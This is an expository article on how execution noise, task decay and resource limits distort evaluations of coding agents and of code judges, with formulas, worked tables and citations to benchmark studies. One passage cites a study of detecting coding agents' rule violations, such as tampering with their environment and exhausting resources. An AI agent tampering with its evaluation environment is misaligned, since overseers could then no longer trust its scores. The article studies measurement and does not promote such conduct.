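A test that was once reliable can start to fail as the software around it changes. Rafi and colleagues tried to reproduce 1,745 known flaky tests that developers had since fixed. They could not reliably reproduce the failure for 421 tests, and another 191 no longer compiled, about half of them because the build could not obtain the packages it needed.

The same decay affects sets of tasks for coding agents. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its makers had reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and had looked for ways to cheat, before they released it. Within months users had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. The audit led to repairs in 28 tasks, which the researchers released as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault:

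- in 16, the instructions and the tests disagreed;
- in 12, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a package, a website or an online service;
- in 8, the environment was inadequate, often because the limits on memory, disk or time were too tight.

The first group contains bad tests, and the other two are sources of execution noise. For the tight limits, Buchanan and colleagues set each budget to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed.

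Language models were poor at spotting the 12 tasks that had decayed. Cheaper models agreed fairly well on which tasks had some fault, but much less on whether decay was the reason. Rerunning the reference solution was more dependable, because decay had broken it in every case. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also reports that published solutions in several other sets of tasks no longer passed their own tests, usually because the environment had changed. Rerunning the solution takes little computing, but it can't catch everything. In the package store that Ding and colleagues rebuilt, the reference solutions passed while other working patches failed.

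A harness can still pass correct responses when its reference solution is broken. Decay was the only fault in eight of the 12 decayed tasks. After the repairs, agents' average pass rates fell on six of those eight, rose on one and stayed the same on the last. In six of the eight, the repair had changed the reference solution. An agent doesn't have to follow that solution, and it can often install another package if one has disappeared.

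Decay can even produce false passes. In the task overfull-hbox, a broken build left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same. Most of this change can't be attributed to decay, because five tasks whose tests had been rejecting valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. A separate repair by the company Z.ai, which Buchanan and colleagues cite, better isolates the effect of the environment. Fixing only the environments, for example by installing a system tool whose absence had crashed the agent, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

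Running an agent also gives the infrastructure more chances to fail than testing a finished patch does, because the agent uses the sandbox throughout its work. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why attempts failed, they first excluded roughly 27% of the attempts because the sandbox, the model provider or another part of the system had broken down.

Evaluators can slow the decay by pinning package versions and keeping their own copies. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both measures for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Running many tasks at once could exceed the download limits of public package sites, so the Laguna developers stored the packages for seven tasks internally. Internal copies protect against intermittent errors from failed downloads and against later changes to the packages.

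### Running old code again and writing new code

Scores for coding agents vary much more between repeated evaluations than these reruns suggest. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two agent programs and two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

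In this experiment the model wrote new code every time. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, small differences in how the computer does the arithmetic can change the choice, and everything after it may differ. Two attempts at one Django task were identical for 93 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task. The harness correctly failed the first attempt and passed the second.

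Results vary far more when an agent attempts the same task again than when the same patch is run again. For one of the stronger combinations of model and agent program, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 76.2% of tasks and all five succeeded on 49.1%, so results were mixed on 27.1%. When Ding and colleagues ran the same patch three times, results were mixed in 0.1% of evaluations. The agents and the numbers of repetitions differ, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

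Unstable errors probably account for very little of the spread in scores. At a rate of 0.1%, a 500-task evaluation would contain about half an unstable verdict on average, and at the upper limit of 0.33%, fewer than two. The typical standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 percentage points, corresponds to 7.5 tasks. Their sandboxes could also have added noise while the agents worked, because the agents ran commands in them, and the experiment did not separate this noise from variation in the model's choices.

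Reducing this spread requires more attempts by the model, not more tests of the same patches. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine complete evaluations of each agent. More attempts would not remove a stable error, though. If a missing package makes every correct patch for a task fail, the new ones will fail too, and the average will converge on the wrong score.

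## Why does noise lower agreement most when nearly all the code is correct?

When models often write wrong code, most discordant pairs contain a real difference, and a few false fails hardly affect a judge's agreement score. When nearly all the code is correct, real differences become rare but false fails do not. Many discordant pairs are then *spurious*, meaning that both responses are correct but the harness failed one by mistake. A judge can do no better than guess on such a pair.

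Suppose two models attempt the same 1,000 tasks. Each writes correct code 95% of the time, independently of the other, and the harness fails 2% of correct responses and never passes an incorrect one. On about 95 tasks, exactly one response is correct. The harness fails that response on about two of them, leaving 93 discordant pairs. Both responses are correct on about 902 tasks, and the harness fails exactly one of the two on about 35 of these. So 35 of the 128 discordant pairs, more than a quarter, are spurious, even though the harness fails only 2% of correct responses.

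### The formula

Let *p* be the share of tasks on which each model is correct, and *f* the false-fail rate. A response passes if it is correct and escapes a false fail, which has probability *p*(1 − *f*). It fails if it is incorrect or suffers a false fail, which has probability (1 − *p*) + *fp*. A discordant pair needs one pass and one fail, in either order:

2 × *p*(1 − *f*) × (*fp* + 1 − *p*).

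A spurious pair needs one correct response that passes and one correct response that fails:

2 × *p*(1 − *f*) × *fp*.

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share of discordant pairs that are spurious:

*s* = *fp* / (*fp* + 1 − *p*).

The share of pairs that are spurious equals the share of recorded failures that are false. The harness never passes incorrect code, so the passing response in a pair is always correct, and the pair is spurious whenever the failing response is correct too. Half the pairs are spurious when false failures are as common as real ones. If the harness fails 2% of correct responses (*f*), this happens when about 98% of all responses are correct (*p*).

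If a judge is right on a share *a* of the real pairs and chooses at random on the spurious ones, its agreement with the harness is

*a*(1 − *s*) + *s*/2.

A perfect judge has *a* = 1, so its agreement is 1 − *s*/2. With *f* = 2%, the formulas give:

| Correct responses (*p*) | Real pairs per 1,000 tasks | Spurious pairs per 1,000 tasks | Spurious share (*s*) | Agreement of a perfect judge | Agreement of a judge right on 90% of real pairs |
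|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 10 | 2.0% | 99.0% | 89.2% |
| 80% | 314 | 25 | 7.4% | 96.3% | 87.0% |
| 95% | 93 | 35 | 27.5% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| 99% | 19 | 38 | 66.4% | 66.8% | 63.4% |

These figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured. Most of the change comes from the real pairs, which become 25 times rarer between the top and bottom rows, while spurious pairs become about four times as common.

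Noise also makes judges look more alike. The agreement formula can be rewritten as

agreement − 1/2 = (1 − *s*)(*a* − 1/2),

so a judge keeps only a share 1 − *s* of its lead over guessing. At *p* = 99%, the perfect judge scores just three points more than a judge that gets one real pair in ten wrong.

Google's records of its own software tests show a similar pattern. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, yet about 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Most edits to working software don't break a given test, so real breakages are rare and flaky results account for many of the changes from pass to fail. If every flaky result were a false fail, the formula would give 84% when about 0.3% of runs had a real breakage. The comparison is approximate because a flaky test can also catch a real fault,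 so some of the 84% were probably not false alarms.

### Is 2% a realistic rate?

The false-fail rate is hard to measure because it requires knowing which responses are correct. If *f* were only the 0.1% rate of mixed verdicts in Ding and colleagues' reruns, *s* would be 1.9% at *p* = 95% and 9.0% at *p* = 99%. But errors that recur on every run also add to *f*, and reruns don't reveal them. If *f* were 5%, which a missing package or a tight time limit could easily cause, *s* would be 49% and 83% at those values of *p*.

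Another result from Ding and colleagues bears more directly on *s*. In their study of SWE-bench Pro, they also reran 112 patches that had failed the official evaluation, each for a task on which some other patch had passed. Nine of the 112 passed every run in every set-up, as did three of a further 63. If the reruns were right, about 7% of these 175 recorded failures were false. However, the researchers did not determine why the results differed, and a patch that passes its tests can still be incorrect.

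### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each model's successes are independent of the other's. In practice, models of similar strength tend to fail the same tasks, which raises *s*. Let *c* be the share of tasks that both models solve. Then

*s* = *fc* / (*fc* + *p* − *c*).

If both models are correct on 95% of tasks and their failures are independent, *c* is 90.25%. If their failures overlap more, so that *c* is 93%, exactly one model succeeds on 4% of tasks instead of 9.5%. There are then fewer real discordant pairs and slightly more tasks on which noise can create a spurious one. The spurious share rises from 27.5% to 48.2%, and a perfect judge's agreement falls from 86.2% to 75.9%. If the two models solved exactly the same tasks, every discordant pair would be spurious.

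False fails can also be correlated, which has the opposite effect. If a missing package makes the harness fail both responses to a task, the pair is not discordant and never reaches the judge. The formula therefore overstates *s* when faults usually affect a whole task, and is more accurate when they affect one response at a time.

False passes matter little when nearly all the code is correct, since there is little incorrect code to pass. With *p* at 95%, adding a 2% false-pass rate to a 2% false-fail rate raises *s* from 27.5% to 27.9% and lowers a perfect judge's agreement from 86.2% to 86.0%. At *p* = 50%, false passes lower agreement as much as false fails do, because they create discordant pairs in which both responses are wrong. On very hard tasks, false passes matter more than false fails. If models solve only 5% of tasks, a 2% false-pass rate lowers agreement as much as a 2% false-fail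 rate does when they solve 95%.

The assumption that a judge guesses on spurious pairs can also be wrong. A judge may prefer code that looks fast, and on a busy machine, slow programs are the most likely to be marked as failing when they are correct. The judge would then agree with the harness's results on more than half of the spurious pairs, and its score would rise because its preference matched the harness's errors.

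The score also depends on how the evaluator combines results from the two presentation orders. Under JudgeBench's stricter rule, on spurious pairs, a judge that guesses independently in each order earns credit a quarter of the time, and one that picks the response shown first never does. If *s* is 27.5% and neither judge makes mistakes on real pairs, the first would score 79.3% and the second 72.5%. Both would score 86.2% if the evaluator averaged the two orders.

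### Sampling until something fails

In many datasets for testing judges, such as CodeJudgeBench, the evaluator draws one passing and one failing response from several attempts at each problem. This gives the harness more chances to make a mistake than comparing single attempts from two models would.

Suppose a model writes eight correct responses to a problem. The evaluator should discard the problem, because there is no bad response to pair with a good one. But with *f* = 2%, the chance of at least one false fail is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9%. When this happens, the problem stays in the dataset, and a correct response is used as the "bad" one.

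Collecting more responses also finds more real pairs, but not at the same rate. Take an invented set of 1,000 problems, of which a model always solves 800 and solves the other 200 half the time:

| | Two responses per problem | Eight responses per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 98 | 195 |
| Spurious pairs | 33 | 123 |
| Spurious share | 25% | 39% |
| Agreement of a perfect judge | 87% | 81% |

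With eight responses, nearly all of the 200 harder problems already supply a pair, so they can't add many more. But the 800 easy problems keep adding spurious pairs as the number of responses goes up.

In the five-response experiment that Jiang and colleagues ran for CodeJudgeBench, exactly four responses passed on 50% of the problems with mixed verdicts for Claude-3.7-Sonnet and 62% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. A single false fail among five correct responses would leave this pattern, but so would a model that is really right four times in five, so we can't tell from these counts how many of the failures were false. The number could be substantial. If Gemini-2.5-Pro had written five correct responses to 600 of the 1,055 problems, and *f* were 2%, about 55 of its 158 lone failures would be false.

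Judges' scores on the same dataset also varied with the model that wrote the code. Given the code alone, twelve judges averaged 79% agreement on Claude-3.7-Sonnet's pairs and 62% on Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Noise would produce such a gap if Gemini-2.5-Pro made fewer real mistakes. Jiang and colleagues instead say their pairs are hard because advanced models make subtler errors. To explain the whole gap, noise would have to make at least 59% of the Gemini-2.5-Pro pairs spurious, and even a perfect judge would then average only about 70%. The best judge scored 73%, which suggests that noise doesn't explain the whole gap, though the margin is thin with only 256 pairs.

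The same selection occurs when an evaluator pools many systems' attempts. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested a judge that scores patches without running them, using 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. On the 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had both passing and failing patches, the judge scored a passing patch above a failing patch for the same task about 83% of the time, on average.

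If all fifteen systems solve a task, it should not be among the 400. But if *f* is 2%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the fifteen patches gets a false fail, in which case a perfect judge would average 50% on that task. If *f* is 0.1%, the chance is 1.5%.

Gerek and colleagues also found that ranking the systems by the judge's scores for their failing patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many tasks they solved. Strong systems' failing patches are probably closer to correct. But false fails would also raise strong systems' scores, because a larger share of their recorded failures are correct patches.

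### Judges that are nearly always right

Even a modest spurious share can lower the measured agreement of very good judges by almost 5 percentage points. Suppose *s* is 10%, which with *f* = 2% corresponds to models that are correct on about 85% of tasks. A judge that is right on 97% of real pairs shows 92.3% agreement, and one that is right on 99% shows 94.1%.

The better judge disagrees with the harness on 5.9% of pairs. Real mistakes account for 0.9 points (1% of the 90% of pairs that are real), and spurious pairs account for the other 5. So about 85% of its apparent errors are noise, compared with 65% for the weaker judge. The better judge makes a third as many real mistakes as the weaker one but has only about 23% fewer disagreements with the harness.

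Noise also increases the number of pairs needed to tell the two judges apart, because their guesses on spurious pairs add random variation to the comparison. If the judges err independently, the difference between them would reach twice its standard error with about 390 pairs when there is no noise, and with about 1,050 when *s* is 10%.

Collecting more data does not raise the ceiling. At *s* = 10%, a perfect judge scores 95%, and a judge that reliably scored higher would have to be predicting the harness's mistakes. Researchers in other fields estimate similar limits. *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished, estimates from 197 hand-checked clips that 97.1% of its labels are right. A model that scored much above 97.1% would be agreeing with labelling errors. The best model tested reached only 86%, so label quality was not yet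 the main limit. A coding judge at 94% with a ceiling of 95% could gain only one more point by judging better.

### Cohen's kappa

Not all judges compare pairs. Some read one response and call it correct or incorrect, and evaluators often summarise how well such a judge matches the harness with *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement two raters would reach if they gave labels independently at their overall rates of "correct" and "incorrect". Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

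Take a judge that is always right, a harness with *f* = 2% and models that are correct 99% of the time. The judge calls 99% of responses correct, and the harness passes 97.02%. By chance they would agree on 96.08% of responses, and they actually agree on 98.02%. Kappa is therefore 1.94 / 3.92, or 0.49. The next table adds other values of *p*, and a useless judge that calls every response correct:

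| Correct responses (*p*) | Perfect judge: agreement | Perfect judge: kappa | "Always correct" judge: agreement | "Always correct" judge: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.98 | 49.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 98.4% | 0.95 | 78.4% | 0 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 0.83 | 93.1% | 0 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0.49 | 97.0% | 0 |

The perfect judge's agreement barely changes, but its kappa falls by half. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is a flaw in kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, traces the "high agreement but low kappa" paradox to a 1990 article by Cicchetti and Feinstein. The study omits kappa from its results because most items in its validation sets have the same expected answer.

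A medical example shows how large the effect can be. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and on "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. In the article's rearranged version of the data, they agreed on "yes" for 27 eyes and on "no" for 26, and kappa was 0.77, although they still disagreed on seven eyes.

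Judges of coding agents have the same problem with rare events. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared Gemini-3-Flash with human annotators at detecting rule violations by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading but −0.01 for tampering with the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values mainly to the rarity of those violations, which meant that a few disagreements had a very large effect on kappa.

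Defenders of kappa reply that it ought to fall. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, note that two raters who each say "yes" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of cases even if their ratings are unrelated. Agreement of 80% would be respectable if the ratings were evenly split, but it is the lowest these two raters could have. Vach and Gerke consider the complaints about kappa exaggerated, since any reasonable measure must account for how common each rating is.

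The useless judge in the table supports their case. At *p* = 99%, its agreement is only one point below the perfect judge's, but its kappa is 0 and the perfect judge's is 0.49. Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative that *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports, would be 0.97 for the useless judge and 0.98 for the perfect one. AC1 has the same form as kappa but, as Vach and Gerke show, it subtracts the disagreement expected by chance, whereas kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. AC1 therefore rises as the ratings become more lopsided, and can be close to 1 even for raters whose answers are unrelated.

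The kappa of 0.49 reflects poor agreement between the judge and the harness about which responses are wrong, but it doesn't show that the judge is at fault. In this example, the harness made all the errors. An evaluator also can't fairly compare a kappa from easy tasks with one from hard tasks, since the same judge and harness would give 0.49 on the easy set and 0.98 on the hard set.

Some critics recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* proposes *specific agreement*, which for each label is the number of cases where both raters gave it, divided by the average number of times the two raters gave it. For the perfect judge at *p* = 99%, this is 99% for "correct" and 50% for "incorrect". The separate figures show that the low agreement is on the failures, which a single coefficient can't show.

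*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that chance correction is irrelevant when the truth is known, and recommends averaging a judge's accuracy on the two classes. This handles the useless judge well, which scores 50% however common correct code is. But when verdicts are noisy, the truth is not known. The perfect judge matches every recorded pass but only a share 1 − *s* of the recorded failures, so its balanced accuracy is 1 − *s*/2. This equals its agreement on discordant pairs and falls to 66.8% at *p* = 99%.

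For discordant pairs, kappa provides no information beyond the agreement score. If the evaluator shows each pair in both orders, the passing response comes first half the time, so chance agreement is always 50% and kappa is twice the agreement minus 1. A perfect judge's kappa is then 1 − *s*, or 0.34 at *p* = 99%. It falls there only because the share of spurious pairs rises.

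## When does noise hide a real difference between models, and when does it invent one?

Spurious pairs also distort comparisons between the models that wrote the code. If the false-fail and false-pass rates are the same for both models, noise shrinks the measured difference and makes it harder to detect, but the better model still scores higher on average. If the harness wrongly passes or fails one model's code more often than the other's (*unequal noise*), the results can hide a real difference, reverse it, or show a difference between two equally good models.

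### Equal noise

Suppose a model's code is correct on a share *p* of tasks. A response passes if it is correct and escapes a false fail, or if it is incorrect and gets a false pass. The model's pass rate is therefore

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*.

For two models with the same *f* and *g*, the first *g* cancels when we subtract one pass rate from the other:

measured gap = (1 − *f* − *g*) × true gap.

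Medical statisticians use the same formula for trials in which a questionnaire sometimes misclassifies patients. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalysed a drug trial whose questionnaire correctly classified 97% of patients who had responded to treatment and 88% of those who had not. In the terms used here, *f* is 3% and *g* is 12%, so the measured gap should be 85% of the true one. The trial found a gap of 34 percentage points between drug and placebo, and the correction raised it to about 40.

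Shrinkage also makes it too easy to conclude that a difference is small, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) points out in a study of computer-designed drugs. With the questionnaire's error rates, a measured gap of 2 points corresponds to a true gap of about 2.35.

Coding harnesses usually have much lower error rates, so they shrink the gap very little. Suppose Model A is correct on 97% of tasks and Model B on 95%, independently of each other, with *f* = 2% and *g* = 0. The pass rates are 95.06% and 93.10%, and the gap falls only from 2 points to 1.96. The number of discordant pairs changes much more:

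| Expected results per 1,000 tasks | No noise | *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Only Model A passes | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| Only Model B passes | 28.5 | 46.0 |
| All discordant pairs | 77.0 | 111.6 |
| Model A's lead | 20.0 | 19.6 |

About 36 of the 111.6 discordant pairs are spurious. On average they split evenly between the models, but in any one evaluation they may favour either one by chance.

The McNemar test shows how much this matters. If Model A alone passes *b* tasks and Model B alone passes *c*, the usual version of the test calculates

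(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. Spurious pairs increase *b* + *c* but, on average, not *b* − *c*. If 1,000 tasks divided exactly as in the table, the result would be 20² / 77 = 5.2 without noise and 19.6² / 111.6 = 3.4 with it. The same two models would differ significantly in the first case and not in the second.

### How many more tasks does noise require?

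Real evaluations don't divide exactly as expected, so evaluators ask how many tasks would give the test a good chance of detecting the difference. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that 80% of evaluations of that size would find a significant difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares methods for answering questions about videos, gives an approximate formula for the smallest gap that a McNemar test can detect with 80% power at the 5% level:

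smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(*d* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share that produce discordant pairs. In that study, two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so *d* was 17.5% and the smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points. A smaller gap can still turn out to be significant, but the test will miss it more than 20% of the time.

Solving the formula for *n* gives 7.85 × *d* / gap². For Models A and B, that comes to:

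- without noise, 7.85 × 0.077 / 0.02², or about 1,500 tasks;
- with noise, 7.85 × 0.1116 / 0.0196², or about 2,280 tasks.

A 2% false-fail rate therefore raises the number of tasks needed by about half. The smaller gap alone would require only 4% more tasks, and the rest of the increase comes from the additional discordant pairs. An evaluator who ignored the noise and planned for 1,500 tasks would have about a 62% chance of detecting the difference instead of 80%. With 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the chance would fall from 36% to 26%.

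The cost of noise depends on how often the models are correct and how much their failures overlap:

| True accuracy of the two models | Tasks needed without noise | Tasks needed with *f* = 2% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 50%, independent | 9,800 | 10,200 | 4% |
| 97% and 95%, independent | 1,500 | 2,280 | 51% |
| 97% and 95%, both correct on 94% of tasks | 790 | 1,550 | 98% |

As with agreement scores, false fails matter little when models are correct only about half the time. In the last row, the models mostly fail on the same tasks. Without noise, this overlap makes the difference between them easier to detect, because few discordant pairs obscure it. But false fails that affect one response at a time add discordant pairs, which removes much of the benefit of testing both models on the same tasks.

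Close contests are also hard to resolve with human preferences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed votes from BigCodeArena, a site where people compare two models' code after seeing it run. In 41% of the code comparisons, the preferred model won no more than 60% of the votes that weren't ties, and Lee estimates that reliably detecting such a preference takes hundreds to thousands of votes. In the example of Models A and B, noise makes a fairly clear contest close by lowering the better model's share of discordant pairs from 63% to 59%. By Lee's formula, which aims for 90% power, detecting the difference then takes about 341 discordant pairs instead of about 156.

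Lee also warns that an inconclusive comparison often means there were too few votes, not that the models are equally good. The same is true of an inconclusive McNemar test on noisy verdicts.

### Can equal noise invent a difference?

If two models are equally good and have the same error rates, their expected pass rates are equal. A significance test at the 5% level will then find a difference about 5% of the time, with or without noise.

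That assumes the errors are independent, but false fails often come in bursts. In the earlier example, a network fault affects one evaluation in ten and fails about 10% of the correct responses in it. If an evaluator tests two models at separate times, there is an 18% chance that the fault affects exactly one of them. That model would score about 10 points lower if nearly all its code were correct. Even though the noise is equal on average, the resulting difference between the models would probably be significant under the McNemar test.

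Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because model services respond more slowly when busy, though it has not measured the effect. Interleaving the runs reduces the risk that such changes distort a comparison. Ding and colleagues did this when they compared sandbox set-ups on SWE-bench Pro, so that a temporary fault would probably affect all the set-ups, not just one.

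### Unequal noise

Now suppose that the harness fails 3% of Model A's correct responses but only 1% of Model B's. Model A is still correct on 97% of tasks and Model B on 95%, but their pass rates are

- Model A: 97% × 0.97 = 94.09%;
- Model B: 95% × 0.99 = 94.05%.

The two-point difference has shrunk to 0.04 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 5.5 million tasks, and the measured gap would still be one-fiftieth of the true one.

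Small changes to the example can reverse the order or create a difference from nothing:

| Truly correct (A, B) | False-fail rate (A, B) | Pass rate (A, B) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 95% | 3%, 1% | 94.09%, 94.05% | Hides the difference |
| 97%, 95% | 4%, 1% | 93.12%, 94.05% | Puts the worse model ahead |
| 96%, 96% | 1%, 3% | 95.04%, 93.12% | Invents a difference |

More tasks make the last two errors more likely. With about 2,380 tasks, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between the two equally good models. With about 10,900, they would have an 80% chance of finding that the worse model in the second row was significantly better.

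Epidemiologists call noise *non-differential misclassification* when it is equal across groups and *differential misclassification* when it is not. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that a larger study reduces random error, but systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one. The direction of the systematic error depends on which group the noise affects more. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated vaccine studies and varied the share of infections that a test detected. When the test detected 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the typical estimate of the odds ratio (the odds of infection with the vaccine divided by the odds without it) was 9% too high. With the rates swapped, it was 4% too low.

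If there are no false passes, false fails lower a model's score by *p* × *f*, where *p* is the share of tasks it answers correctly and *f* is its false-fail rate. When nearly all the code is correct, a two-point difference in false-fail rates changes the gap between two models' scores by almost two points. If both models were correct on 30% of tasks, the same difference would change the gap by about 0.6 points.

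Noise can affect two models unequally even if the harness treats every response to a task in the same way, because a false fail lowers a model's score only on tasks it would have solved. Suppose a broken environment fails every response to ten hard tasks in a set of 500. If Model A would have solved nine of them and Model B two, the fault reduces Model A's lead by 1.4 percentage points.

The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 show a similar pattern, although most of the improvement came from fixing tests rather than environments. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks, 19 of them hard. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, gained over seven points more than the overall trend predicted and climbed three places. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard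 tasks.

### When models get different resources

Testing each model in a different set-up is the most direct way to create an unequal comparison. Public leaderboards often do this because developers may run their own evaluations.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and errors in its computing cluster were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster stopped a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider allowed temporary overuse.

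The researchers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap. They used the same Claude model, agent program and tasks throughout.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, not significant (*p* = 0.40) |
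| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher, significant (*p* < 0.01) |

Two developers could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and report scores six points apart.

Raising resource limits from the specification to three times that level cut infrastructure errors by 3.7 points but did not significantly raise the score. Anthropic found that most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution. Treating the full 5.8% infrastructure error rate as the false-fail rate would therefore greatly overestimate how many passes were lost.

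Going from a cap of three times the specification to no cap reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from an infrastructure error had succeeded, that would leave more than 2 points of the increase unexplained. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra resources let the agent use approaches that would not otherwise work, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

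In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. The memory limit can therefore determine which model passes, even when both run in the same sandbox.

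The memory limit changed how the agents could work, and part of the six-point difference comes from that rather than from grading errors. Calling the out-of-memory failure a false fail would be misleading, because the model never produced a correct response. Anthropic considers both tight and generous limits legitimate for testing agents, but a score is hard to interpret if readers don't know which limits applied.

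The experiment provides less evidence about how much the effect differs between models. Anthropic repeated the main test on several of its own models and found that more resources helped all of them, but by different amounts. It did not publish the figures. It also saw similar trends in other companies' models, but did not test them rigorously.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with different amounts of memory. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, which is still enough to matter when two entries are a point apart.

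Time limits can also create large differences. Buchanan and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.4, in two agent programs, OpenAI's Codex and the simpler Terminus-2. Codex scored about 20 points higher with the standard time limits, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from about 30 points to 5. The original gaps therefore mostly reflected how quickly the programs worked.

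More than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in timeouts, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. These timeouts are true failures if the agent is supposed to finish within the limit. But someone who wants to know which agent can solve more tasks, given enough time, would get the wrong impression from the standard scores.

### When the same set-up affects different code differently

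Finished patches give cleaner evidence about grading errors, because the code can't change in response to the sandbox. In the first of their two studies, Ding and colleagues tested whether cutting off the network made a harness reject patches that the official SWE-bench Pro evaluation had accepted. Before collecting the main data, they committed to treating the problem as confirmed only if the harness wrongly rejected at least 3% of the patches.

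They drew 312 accepted patches for 120 tasks. For 281 of them, written by seven models, they could reproduce the official pass and complete the necessary checks. None of the 281 failed without the network. However, only 59 of them, on 25 tasks in the Go programming language, could have revealed a problem, because only those tasks relied on packages that the harness downloaded during testing. For the other 222, the set-ups with and without the network option were identical.

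The researchers calculate that ruling out a true failure rate of 3% would have taken 99 independent patches without a failure. They could not check another 13 Go patches, and counting all of those as failures would raise the upper limit on that rate from about 5% to 27%. Even a 3% rate could matter when comparing models, because if the losses all fell on one model, they would erase the two-point lead in the earlier example.

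A follow-up on 63 more Go tasks did not settle the question. Two patches each failed one of three runs without the network, but both failures came from a crash that also occurred with a reference solution that had all its packages available. Without that check, it would have been easy to blame the missing network for both.

Ding and colleagues did find false fails in the smaller, specially chosen group of tasks described earlier. Six of 15 accepted patches failed there because the store of packages had been built from the reference solutions. On one task, three models had each added a version of a small library that was missing from the reference solution's list.

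This problem would rarely affect a model that tends to choose the same packages as the original developers, but a model that tends to choose others could fail many tasks because of it. The experiment doesn't show that any particular model is at a disadvantage, though. The six rejected patches came from five leaderboard runs by four models, and no run had more than two.

Differences in how models present their code can have the same effect. Rabbi and colleagues tested three models, one of which, Magicoder, mixed prose into some of its programs. If those programs were otherwise correct, a harness that did not remove the prose would lower Magicoder's score by at least four points more than it lowered the other two models' scores.

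### A faulty parser and a changed leaderboard

False passes can be unequal too. *UTBoost* examined patches from the SWE-bench leaderboards of December 2024 and found that incorrect patches had passed because the tests missed some bugs and because a parser was faulty. Only the faulty parser is a source of execution noise.

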